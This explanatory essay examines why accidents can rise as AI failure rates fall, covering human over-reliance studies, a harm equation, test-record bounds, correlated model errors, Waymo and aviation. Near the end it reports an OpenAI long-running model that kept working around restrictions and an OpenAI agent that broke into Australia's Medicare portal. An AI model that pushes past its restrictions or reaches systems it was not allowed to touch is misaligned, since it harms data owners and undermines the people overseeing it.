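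Other recent results limit the projection account. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) had 577 people use an AI that drew diagrams with error rates of 10%, 30% or 50%. People used it less when they saw more errors. Dreyfuss and Raux's account predicts that errors on easy diagrams should reduce use more than errors on hard ones, but the study found no significant difference. In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), trust varied by task among 20 students who used the same agent for five tasks. They trusted it less to draft emails than to give advice, and they wanted much more strongly to approve the emails before it acted, though the sample is tiny.

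Human difficulty can also be a good guide to AI performance. *SciPredict* (2026) tested models on predicting the results of scientific experiments and found that they did worse on questions that people rated as harder. The models' own difficulty ratings were much less informative. METR's time horizons depend on a similar relationship, in which agents succeed less often on tasks that take people longer. Judging AI by human difficulty works better in some fields than in others, and GPT-3.5's results on school mathematics were an extreme case.

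### Consultants who followed GPT-4

The experiment that introduced the phrase "jagged technological frontier" shows what can happen when professionals trust a system on the wrong task. Dell'Acqua and colleagues randomly assigned 758 Boston Consulting Group consultants to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short overview of prompt writing. Some consultants had to develop a new product and plan its launch, which GPT-4 could do well. Others got a brand strategy case that combined figures in a spreadsheet with subtle clues in interview notes. The researchers designed this case so that GPT-4 would get it wrong.

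Harvard Business School's *What a Landmark AI Study Tells Us About When to Trust* (2026) reports results from the version of the study published in March 2026. On the product task, consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more of the subtasks, worked about 25% faster and received quality ratings about 32% higher. Those who had scored in the lower half on an initial assessment improved by 31%, and those in the upper half by 11%. The 2023 working paper had reported these gains as 43% and 17%.

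On the brand strategy case, AI made the consultants worse.

| Condition | Correct answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 84.5% | 15.5% |
| GPT-4 | 70.6% | 29.4% |
| GPT-4 and the overview | 60% | 40% |

GPT-4 processed the figures correctly but missed the clue in the interviews, and many consultants accepted its wrong conclusion. According to the working paper, graders also gave higher ratings to recommendations from consultants with AI, whether or not the recommendations were correct. A manager who read only the recommendation would have had trouble spotting the error.

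Each consultant did only one of the two tasks, so the experiment can't show that success with the product caused misplaced trust in the strategy case. The consultants may have trusted GPT-4 because of their earlier experience with it, or because its analysis of this case read well. The researchers also chose a task on which GPT-4 failed, so the 14-to-24-point drop shows how much damage a failure can do but not how often failures happen. GPT-4 dates from early 2023, and current models might well find the clue. Repeating the experiment today would require a new case that looks manageable but that a current model gets wrong.

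Newer field experiments mostly measure productivity on ordinary work. In 2025, Dell'Acqua, Mollick and others reported an experiment with 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble, in which individuals with AI produced ideas about as good as those of two-person teams without it. The experiment included no task designed to make the AI fail.

In METR's 2025 trial, experienced programmers trusted AI to save them time and couldn't tell from experience that it was slowing them down. Sixteen programmers completed 246 tasks in software projects they knew well, with AI allowed on about half of the tasks, chosen at random. They expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%, but they had actually taken 19% longer with it. In a later round that METR reported in February 2026, returning programmers took an estimated 18% less time with AI, though the margin of error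 included the possibility of no effect. AI tools have probably improved enough to reverse the slowdown.

### Doctors who received wrong diagnoses

Ihsan Qazi and colleagues tested how doctors react to wrong AI advice in a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025. They asked 44 doctors, who had all completed 20 hours of training in using AI, to diagnose six written cases with optional advice from GPT-4o. One group received correct advice on every case, while the researchers planted errors in the other group's advice on three cases.

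Diagnostic scores averaged 84.9% in the group given correct advice and 73.3% in the group given flawed advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. If both groups did equally well on the three cases with no planted errors, the difference on the other three was about 28 points.

The trial compared bad advice with good advice, so it can't show how the doctors would have done alone. Good advice may have raised one group's scores while bad advice lowered the other's. The sample was also small, and the doctors worked on written cases instead of with patients. Still, the trial gives reason to doubt that general training in AI is enough to protect professionals from plausible mistakes.

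### Less attention when errors are rare

A doctor should eventually become suspicious of advice that is wrong in half of all cases, but a system that fails once in a thousand cases gives people much less reason to stay alert. Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in *Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper about the automation of industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate a job because they consider people unreliable, then ask people to watch for the failures. Yet earlier research had shown that even motivated people lose focus after about half an hour of watching a display on which almost nothing happens.

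Bainbridge added that operators who seldom do a job by hand lose the skill they need when the automation fails. The most successful automated systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice.

In a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, Linda Onnasch and colleagues found that automating more of a job improved people's performance and reduced their workload when the automation worked, but worsened their performance when it failed. The losses were most likely once the automation moved from analysing information to choosing actions. Most of this evidence concerns how much of the job a machine does, so it applies more directly to the move from chatbots to agents than to falling error rates.

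In a 1993 experiment by Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh, participants flew a simulated aircraft while an automatic system monitored the engines for faults. They caught about 82% of the faults the system missed when its reliability varied, but only about 33% when its reliability stayed constant. Steady performance seems to have encouraged them to stop checking.

The best evidence about the effect of rarity itself comes from studies in which people search images. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools among other objects in images that resembled X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

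Later work complicated this result. In 2007 Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff let people correct their last answer, and most of the effect disappeared, which suggests that many of the misses were hasty key presses. But in 2009 Michael Van Wert and colleagues found that corrections helped much less when the images looked more like real luggage. Wolfe's later experiments also showed that people searching for rare targets raise fewer false alarms. They become less willing to report a target, which isn't quite the same as paying less attention.

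The evidence is mixed on whether trained professionals miss more abnormalities when abnormalities are rare. In 2003, David Gur and colleagues found no significant effect when radiologists read chest images in a laboratory. In 2013, Karla Evans and colleagues added mammograms to a hospital's normal work, where cancer is rare, and also had radiologists read the same cases in a set where half showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in normal work and 12% in the set where half the cases showed cancer.

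These studies make it likely that people who check AI systems will miss a larger share of errors as errors become rarer. The size of the effect is uncertain, because looking for a tool in an image is quite different from checking a report for a false assumption. A person can miss a larger share of errors and still miss fewer in total.

### Giving up on a useful system

People can also trust a system too little. In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey coined the term "algorithm aversion" for the tendency to abandon an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. Participants were less likely to rely on a statistical model if they had watched it make forecasts, even when they had seen it beat a human forecaster.

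The survey by Vafa and colleagues shows a similar imbalance. Their model of people's beliefs predicted a 46% chance that someone would revise their expectations after a wrong answer and a 32% chance after a right one. People who already expect a system to be right can reasonably give more weight to an error than to a success, so this difference alone doesn't show that they overreact to errors.

Dreyfuss and Raux found clearer evidence with Dewey, a chatbot that answers parents' questions. They showed 905 current or expecting parents real mistakes Dewey had made. The answers were equally useless, but some were more understandable mistakes. For example, if a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy, advice on where to install the seat is a more understandable mistake than advice on baby food.

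Trust fell 75% more after the stranger mistakes than after the understandable ones. Afterwards, 39% of the parents who had seen the stranger mistakes chose a link to the chatbot over a link to articles, compared with 49% of the other group. Only about 6 people (1.3%) in the first group and 15 (3.3%) in the second went on to use the chatbot, so the effect on use is much less certain than the effect on trust. Most of Dewey's answers were very useful, so many of the parents who turned it down probably missed out on useful help.

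Experience can correct both kinds of error if people find out how the work turned out. Participants in the study by Biswas and colleagues saw the right answer after every round, and their beliefs moved towards the truth. METR's programmers got no such feedback, because they couldn't see how long the same task would have taken without AI. The consultants wouldn't have learned of their mistakes from the case itself either. People are therefore most likely to keep trusting a system at something it does badly when nobody checks the results.

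### Remedies that researchers have measured

One remedy for misplaced trust is to include expressions of doubt in a system's answers. In 2024 Sunnie Kim and colleagues gave 404 people medical questions and, in most conditions, answers from a fictional AI search engine. When an answer began with a phrase like "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less often and got more questions right. Impersonal wording, such as "It's not clear, but", had a weaker effect. Some people still accepted wrong answers, and the remedy works only if the expressions of doubt appear on the answers that are more likely to be wrong.

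Another way to reduce overreliance is to make people think before they see the AI's advice. In 2021, Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested several designs that did this, including one that asked people to decide for themselves first and one that made them wait. These designs reduced overreliance more than explaining the AI's suggestion did. But people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most, so a company that wants satisfied users has some reason not to adopt them.

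General instruction has worked less well. The consultants who received the overview of prompting did worse on the strategy case than those who had only GPT-4, and the Pakistani doctors still made mistakes after 20 hours of training. Neither experiment tested training on the specific tasks a system fails at. Biswas and colleagues suggest giving users this kind of information as they work, for example by showing how many answers of a certain type have proved correct. Morris and colleagues propose comparing a model's measured strengths and weaknesses with those its users perceive, which would show where users most need the information.

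Practice with frequent errors seems a more promising remedy for declining attention. Wolfe and colleagues found in 2007 that people missed fewer rare targets after short bursts of searching with frequent targets and immediate feedback. Similarly, software at many airports inserts images of weapons into the X-rays that screeners inspect. A company could plant known errors in an AI system's work in the same way. Its checkers would see errors often enough to keep looking for them, and the company would learn what share they catch.

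## How accidents can increase while the failure rate falls

As a system's errors become rarer, people tend to check it less and use it more. Together, these changes can outweigh the lower error rate and increase the number of accidents.

### Uses, failures, checks and severity

Expected harm is the product of four quantities:

expected harm = uses × failure rate × share of failures not caught × average severity.

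The table follows an imaginary system through three stages. Severity stays the same throughout.

| Stage | Uses | Failure rate | Failures | Catch rate | Uncaught failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 1,000 | 10% | 100 | 90% | 10 |
| Middle | 100,000 | 1% | 1,000 | 60% | 400 |
| Late | 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 100 | 50% | 50 |

Between the early and middle stages, the failure rate falls to a tenth of its earlier level, but use grows a hundredfold and the share of failures that go uncaught quadruples, from 10% to 40%. Uncaught failures therefore grow by a factor of 100 × 1/10 × 4 = 40. Between the middle and late stages, use grows tenfold, the failure rate falls to a hundredth, and the uncaught share rises from 40% to 50%, so uncaught failures fall to 10 × 1/100 × 1.25 = 1/8 of their middle-stage number.

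The chance that a use ends in an uncaught failure falls at each stage, from 1% to 0.4% to 0.005%. A customer deciding whether to use the system cares about that chance, while a regulator or an insurer also has to care about the total number of such failures.

Harm rises whenever uses, the uncaught share and severity together grow by a larger factor than the failure rate falls by. In continuous growth rates, the product becomes a sum:

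growth of harm = growth of uses + growth of uncaught share + growth of severity − rate of decline in failures per use.

Harm rises while the first three terms add up to more than the fourth, and falls once they add up to less. A new technology could plausibly go through both stages, because use often grows fast at first and levels off once most people who want the product have it. The failure rate may fall more steadily, if each further nine of reliability takes about the same work, as Karpathy believes. But agents can start other agents, so their use may keep growing long after the number of human users has levelled off.

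Time horizons give a rough idea of how fast the failure rate falls. On short tasks of fixed length, doubling an agent's half-life roughly halves its failure rate. If half-lives double every seven months, the failure rate falls by a factor of 3.3 a year, and if they double every four months, by a factor of 8. A company whose use of agents grows faster than that will see more failures each year, even if its checks stay just as good.

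This assumes that the tasks stay the same. Companies are likely to give better agents longer tasks, and then the failure rate may not fall at all. If an agent has a constant hazard and its tasks are always half as long as its half-life, it will fail 29% of them, whatever the half-life is.

### Capability and choices about deployment

The failure rate depends mainly on capability, though a company also affects it by choosing which tasks to give the system. Severity depends much more on deployment. An agent with read-only access to a database can't delete it, and a shop that limits automatic refunds to $50 can't lose more than that on any one refund. Developers and their customers decide how widely to use a system. The catch rate depends on both capability and deployment, because a system that flags its doubtful work is easier to check, but someone still has to pay for the checking.

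In the middle stage, a company could bring uncaught failures back down to 10 by catching 99% of failures or by limiting use to 2,500, though both have drawbacks. The 100,000 uses include 99,000 successes, compared with 900 in the early stage. Whether the extra successes justify 390 more accidents depends on how harmful the accidents are.

The terms also affect one another, because a lower failure rate gives people a reason to use a system more. If use is proportional to 1/f^e, where f is the failure rate and e measures how strongly use responds to f, then the number of failures is proportional to f^(1−e). When e is greater than 1, lowering the failure rate increases the number of failures, even if no one relaxes the checks. In the table, e is 2 between the early and middle stages and 0.5 between the middle and late ones.

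Severity can respond in the same way, because people give more access to agents they trust. Average severity must be averaged over uncaught failures only. If checkers catch mostly small, obvious mistakes, the failures they miss will be more severe on average than failures overall.

### How much a clean test record can rule out

A developer would like to know before release which stage a system has reached. If its true failure rate is f, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − f)^n. This chance is 5% when f is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So after n trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n.

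A thousand trials without a failure put an upper bound of 0.3% on the failure rate, which still allows 3,000 failures over a million uses, thirty times as many as in the late stage. Showing that the rate is at most 0.01% takes 30,000 trials without a failure, and a system that fails exactly 0.01% of the time has only a 5% chance of completing them without one. To have a 90% chance of passing, a system would need a failure rate nearly 30 times lower than 0.01%.

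*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, works out what this means for driverless cars. In 2013, Americans had 1.09 deaths and 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles of driving. The table shows how far driverless cars would have to travel to support three claims with 95% confidence. The distances in the last row also give an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real.

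| Claim | Miles needed for deaths | Miles needed for injuries |
|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than for human drivers, if none occur in testing | 275 million | 3.9 million |
| The rate is known to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| The rate is 20% lower than for human drivers | 11 billion | 161 million |

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover 11 billion. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers can't demonstrate safety by test driving alone, and that safety becomes harder to measure as the cars improve.

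Ten years later, a much larger fleet has driven far enough to test only the easier claims. The driverless taxi company Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. That is enough to compare injuries, but just short of the minimum needed to test a claim about deaths, and that minimum is enough only if nobody dies. At the 4 million miles a week that Waymo has reported, driving the 11 billion miles needed to detect a 20% improvement would take about 53 years. A larger improvement would take less time to detect.

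One objection is that engineers know more about a car than its mileage when they put it on the road. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on an engineering mailing list, describes research that starts with the confidence engineers already had and estimates how much safe driving adds to it. Suppose engineers think there is a 10% chance that a system has a serious flaw and fails once in 1,000 uses, and a 90% chance that it fails once in a million. After 3,000 uses without a failure, the chance of the flaw drops to about 0.6%. If they had started at 50%, it would still be almost 5%. This approach is more realistic, but the result depends heavily on the initial estimate, and strong claims remain hard to prove, according to the post.

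Both calculations also assume that the trials resemble later use and that the system doesn't change. Developers replace language models every few months, and users keep finding new uses for them.

### Forecasting failures from near misses

A test result of "no failure" doesn't show how close some of the queries may have come to producing one. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated how likely each test query was to produce a bad response, even if it hadn't produced one. They then used the riskiest queries to predict how risky the worst query would be in a much larger set.

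The method relies on a pattern in the probabilities of the riskiest queries. If p is the probability that the riskiest query gets a bad response, each tenfold increase in the number of queries tends to multiply −log p by about the same factor. Suppose the riskiest of 100 queries has a probability of 0.1% (10^−3) and the riskiest of 1,000 has a probability of 1% (10^−2). The exponent has shrunk by a third. If it shrinks by a third with each further tenfold increase, the riskiest of 10,000 queries will have a probability of about 5% (10^−1.33), and the riskiest of 100,000 about 13%. In practice, the researchers convert the ten highest probabilities to −log(−log p), fit a straight line to the results, and extend it.

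They tested this mainly on requests for instructions to make dangerous substances, using Claude models from 2024. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. When they forecast the risk of the single riskiest query, across test sets of different sizes, 72% of the forecasts were that close. The method underestimated the riskiest query's risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

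Some misses were very large. The average error for the riskiest query was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the remaining 28% must have been off by a factor of roughly 3,000 or more on average. Most of these errors probably involved very small probabilities, since the average absolute error was under 2 percentage points.

The researchers also forecast the chance of at least one bad response during a deployment, which can be high even when each query is unlikely to produce one. If 10,000 queries each have a 0.01% chance of a bad response, the chance of at least one is 63%.

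In another experiment, researchers gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet up to 100,000 descriptions of its role and asked multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power. The forecasts were off by 5 percentage points on average. They were off by 14 points on the questions where a developer most needs a forecast, those for which no description in the test set had made the bad answer the more likely one.

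Jones and colleagues tested the method on at most a thousandfold increase in queries, and they drew the test queries and the later ones from the same source. The method can therefore help when the number of familiar requests grows, but it can't account for a new kind of request or an attacker who adapts to the model's responses.

### Failures that happen together

Expected harm also doesn't show whether failures are spread out or happen together. In the late stage, the average of 50 uncaught failures a year could come from unrelated mistakes, and the yearly number would then usually be between 36 and 64. It could also come from one hidden fault that has a 1-in-1,000 chance of surfacing in any year and affects 50,000 people when it does. Almost every year would then have no uncaught failures, but a year when the fault surfaced could do more than 50,000 times the damage of one failure if it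 overwhelmed the hospitals or banks that normally deal with single mistakes.

People who use the same model are exposed to the same faults. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that using different models helps less than one might expect. On one set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% expected by chance. On a second set, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company picked the same wrong answer more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

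Shared mistakes are a problem for anyone who uses one model to check another. Suppose a model gets 1,000 multiple-choice questions wrong, and the checking model gets 500 of the same questions wrong. If they choose the same wrong answer on 60% of those 500, the checker approves 300 errors. It would approve about 167 if it picked at random among three wrong answers. Kim and colleagues found that models acting as judges overrated less accurate models because they shared some of their mistakes.

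The consequences can also fall repeatedly on the same person. In a simulated job market, 20 firms each used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews. If each firm had ranked applicants at random, only 0.3% would have got none. Much of this difference could be legitimate, since all the firms had the same job description and some applicants presumably matched it poorly.

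How much of the agreement is excessive depends on what it is compared with. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that models also agree because some questions are hard for all of them. Suppose 40% of questions are hard, and two models each get every easy question and half of the hard ones right. Each is 80% accurate. If their errors were independent across all questions, both would be wrong on 4% of them. But if their errors are independent only within the hard questions, both are wrong on 10%.

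This objection matters more for explaining why the models agree than for predicting harm, because a second model that fails on the same hard cases is a poor backup whatever the reason. Kim and colleagues avoid part of the objection by looking at which wrong answer the models chose. But models may still agree because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and where the answer key is mistaken, accurate models will agree on the true answer and all be marked wrong.

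*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports even stronger agreement on 568 forecasting questions, with correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. These figures are weaker evidence than they look, because two forecasters who answered "50%" to every question would have perfectly correlated errors, since each outcome would give both the same error. Some answers may also have been in the training data.

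One advantage of shared faults is that a developer can stop or repair every copy at once. Waymo's recent experience illustrates both this advantage and the drawback.

### Waymo on city streets and freeways

By Waymo's count, its cars were involved in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. That is 82% fewer, or 841 fewer crashes over the whole distance. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections but only 48% fewer front-to-rear collisions, including those in which another driver ran into the Waymo car.

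In *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) reports that its independent study found 68% fewer crashes of the kind people would normally report to the police than human drivers had. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) reports that the study also found 81% fewer injury crashes, close to Waymo's own figure. For all reportable crashes, the reduction was 76% in Phoenix and 35% in San Francisco, but in Austin the cars crashed slightly more than people did, though the sample was small.

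Waymo's relative safety has held steady as its mileage has grown. Waymo (2026) reports an 82% reduction in injury crashes at both 170 million and 220 million miles. If the crash rate stays the same, more driving means more crashes. At 4 million miles a week, Waymo's cars would be in about 2.7 injury crashes a week, and doubling the fleet would double that number.

Human drivers covering the same 4 million miles would have about 15 accidents. Accidents involving Waymo can therefore increase while total accidents decrease, provided that the taxis mostly replace human driving. The comparison is weaker if people would otherwise have walked or taken the train, or if the taxis drive many empty miles between passengers. The harm equation includes only the new system's failures, so anyone using it to judge a technology also has to subtract the failures the technology prevents.

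The 82% figure doesn't cover freeways, which Waymo left out of its comparison with human drivers. On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company from the state's freeways. According to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, three Waymo cars had entered an active construction closure on US Route 101, and another appeared to try to get around a highway patrol car that was holding back traffic. Waymo told reporters that nobody was hurt. Its cars had also driven into construction zones in May, and the department called the freeway service an "imminent hazard" because the problem had come back after corrective measures.

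Three cars entered the same closure, which suggests a shared weakness, though something unusual about the site may also have contributed. The lack of injuries is only weak evidence that such entries are safe. Even if cars had entered closures ten times without hurting anyone, the 95% upper bound on the chance of an injury per entry would be about 26%.

The response was as widespread as the fault. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) reports that Waymo stopped freeway rides everywhere, although the order applied only to California. It had offered them in five areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). The cars kept running on city streets, where the evidence of their safety is strong. The pause cuts the number of trips through freeway construction zones to zero until Waymo can reduce the failure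 rate there.

### OpenAI's long-running model and the Medicare breach

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a similar experience with a model built to work alone for very long periods. Employees using the model under monitoring saw unwanted actions that the company's tests hadn't revealed. Earlier models usually gave up when they hit a restriction, but this one often kept trying. That persistence helped the model solve hard problems but also gave it more chances to do something it shouldn't.

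OpenAI paused access and wrote new tests based on the failures. It trained the model to remember its instructions better during long runs and added a monitor that examines the whole sequence of actions and can stop a run. When OpenAI replayed some situations where the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and staff judged the rest to be low in severity. The company then restored limited access and reported no serious cases in the following weeks.

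The small scale of the release did much to limit the risk here. OpenAI didn't know the failure rate, but few people were using the model, and someone was watching. The later evidence is weaker, because the replays covered situations that OpenAI already knew about. A few weeks without a serious case put an upper bound on the rate of serious failures only if we know the number of runs, which OpenAI didn't give.

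In another failure, an OpenAI agent broke into the Australian government's Medicare Statistics Portal in June 2026 and opened public and non-public files (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*). The agent was working on a health research task, according to *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (Health Tech World, 2026). The government learned of the breach only in September. *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’ for OpenAI* (Kobie, 2026) describes officials' anger at the delay.

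One breach can't show whether agents are becoming more or less dangerous, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how many research tasks its agents completed without incident. It does show that an agent given a harmless task can still fail seriously. The delay in discovering the breach also matters, because finding a failure months later doesn't count as catching it. Until the victim knows about the failure, neither the victim nor anyone with a similar system can do much to prevent another.

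### How airline deaths fell as traffic grew

Commercial aviation is a strong counterexample to the idea that more use brings more accidents. In 2024, Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT estimated that the worldwide risk of death fell 39-fold, from one in 350,000 passenger boardings in 1968–1977 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–2022. Passenger numbers grew only about tenfold between the mid-1970s and 2019, so deaths from accidents fell too, from more than 2,000 in 1972 to a few hundred in a typical year now.

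Aviation deaths probably rose before they fell. They tended to increase in the 1950s and 1960s as air travel spread, even though the risk per mile was already falling. The later decline lasted for decades, even as traffic grew enormously and increasing cockpit automation reduced how much pilots flew by hand.

Airlines and their regulators worked on every term in the equation. Rabanser and colleagues describe how aviation authorities classify failures by severity and set a separate probability target for each class. A part whose failure would destroy the aircraft therefore has to meet a much stricter standard than one whose failure is harmless. Regulators also require critical software to behave exactly the same way every time. Pilots stay in practice by rehearsing rare emergencies in simulators. After a crash, independent investigators publish the cause so other airlines can fix the same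 fault.

Test flights alone couldn't have shown that aircraft met the target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. By the 3/n rule, that would take 3 billion hours without a catastrophe, or about 340,000 years of nonstop flight by a single aircraft. Engineers rely largely on independent backups instead. Two independent systems that each fail once in 100,000 hours will both fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. But if just 1% of each system's failures have a cause that disables both, they will fail together about once in 10 million hours, which is a hundred times the target rate.

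Even in aviation, a shared fault can contribute to more than one fatal accident. The Boeing 737 MAX's flight-control software could push the nose down in response to a single faulty sensor, and two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. Regulators then grounded the whole fleet.

Most AI systems lack these conditions. A false statement in a report may never be noticed, unlike an aircraft crash. Experience with an aircraft design accumulates over decades of service, while a language model may be obsolete within a year. Anyone can give a general-purpose agent a task that its developer never tested. Backups built from other language models may make the same errors as the agent, as the work on correlated errors suggests. Driverless taxis are closer to aviation because they have a narrow job, a regulator that can withdraw permission and a legal duty to report crashes, though the insurers'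 study found that federal monitoring still needs improvement.

### When a hump can be avoided

In the three-stage example, keeping the catch rate at 90% would reduce uncaught failures in the middle stage from 400 to 100. That is still ten times as many as in the early stage, so better checking alone wouldn't prevent the temporary rise. If the company also limited use to 10,000 until the failure rate fell further, the middle stage would have 10 uncaught failures, the same as the early stage. The late stage would also have 10 if its catch rate stayed at 90%.

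The later fall isn't guaranteed either. If the failure rate stopped improving at 0.1% instead of reaching 0.01%, and half of the failures were caught, a million uses would produce 500 uncaught failures, and the total would keep rising with use. A company that expands now because it expects the failure rate to fall later is relying on improvements that nobody has measured yet.
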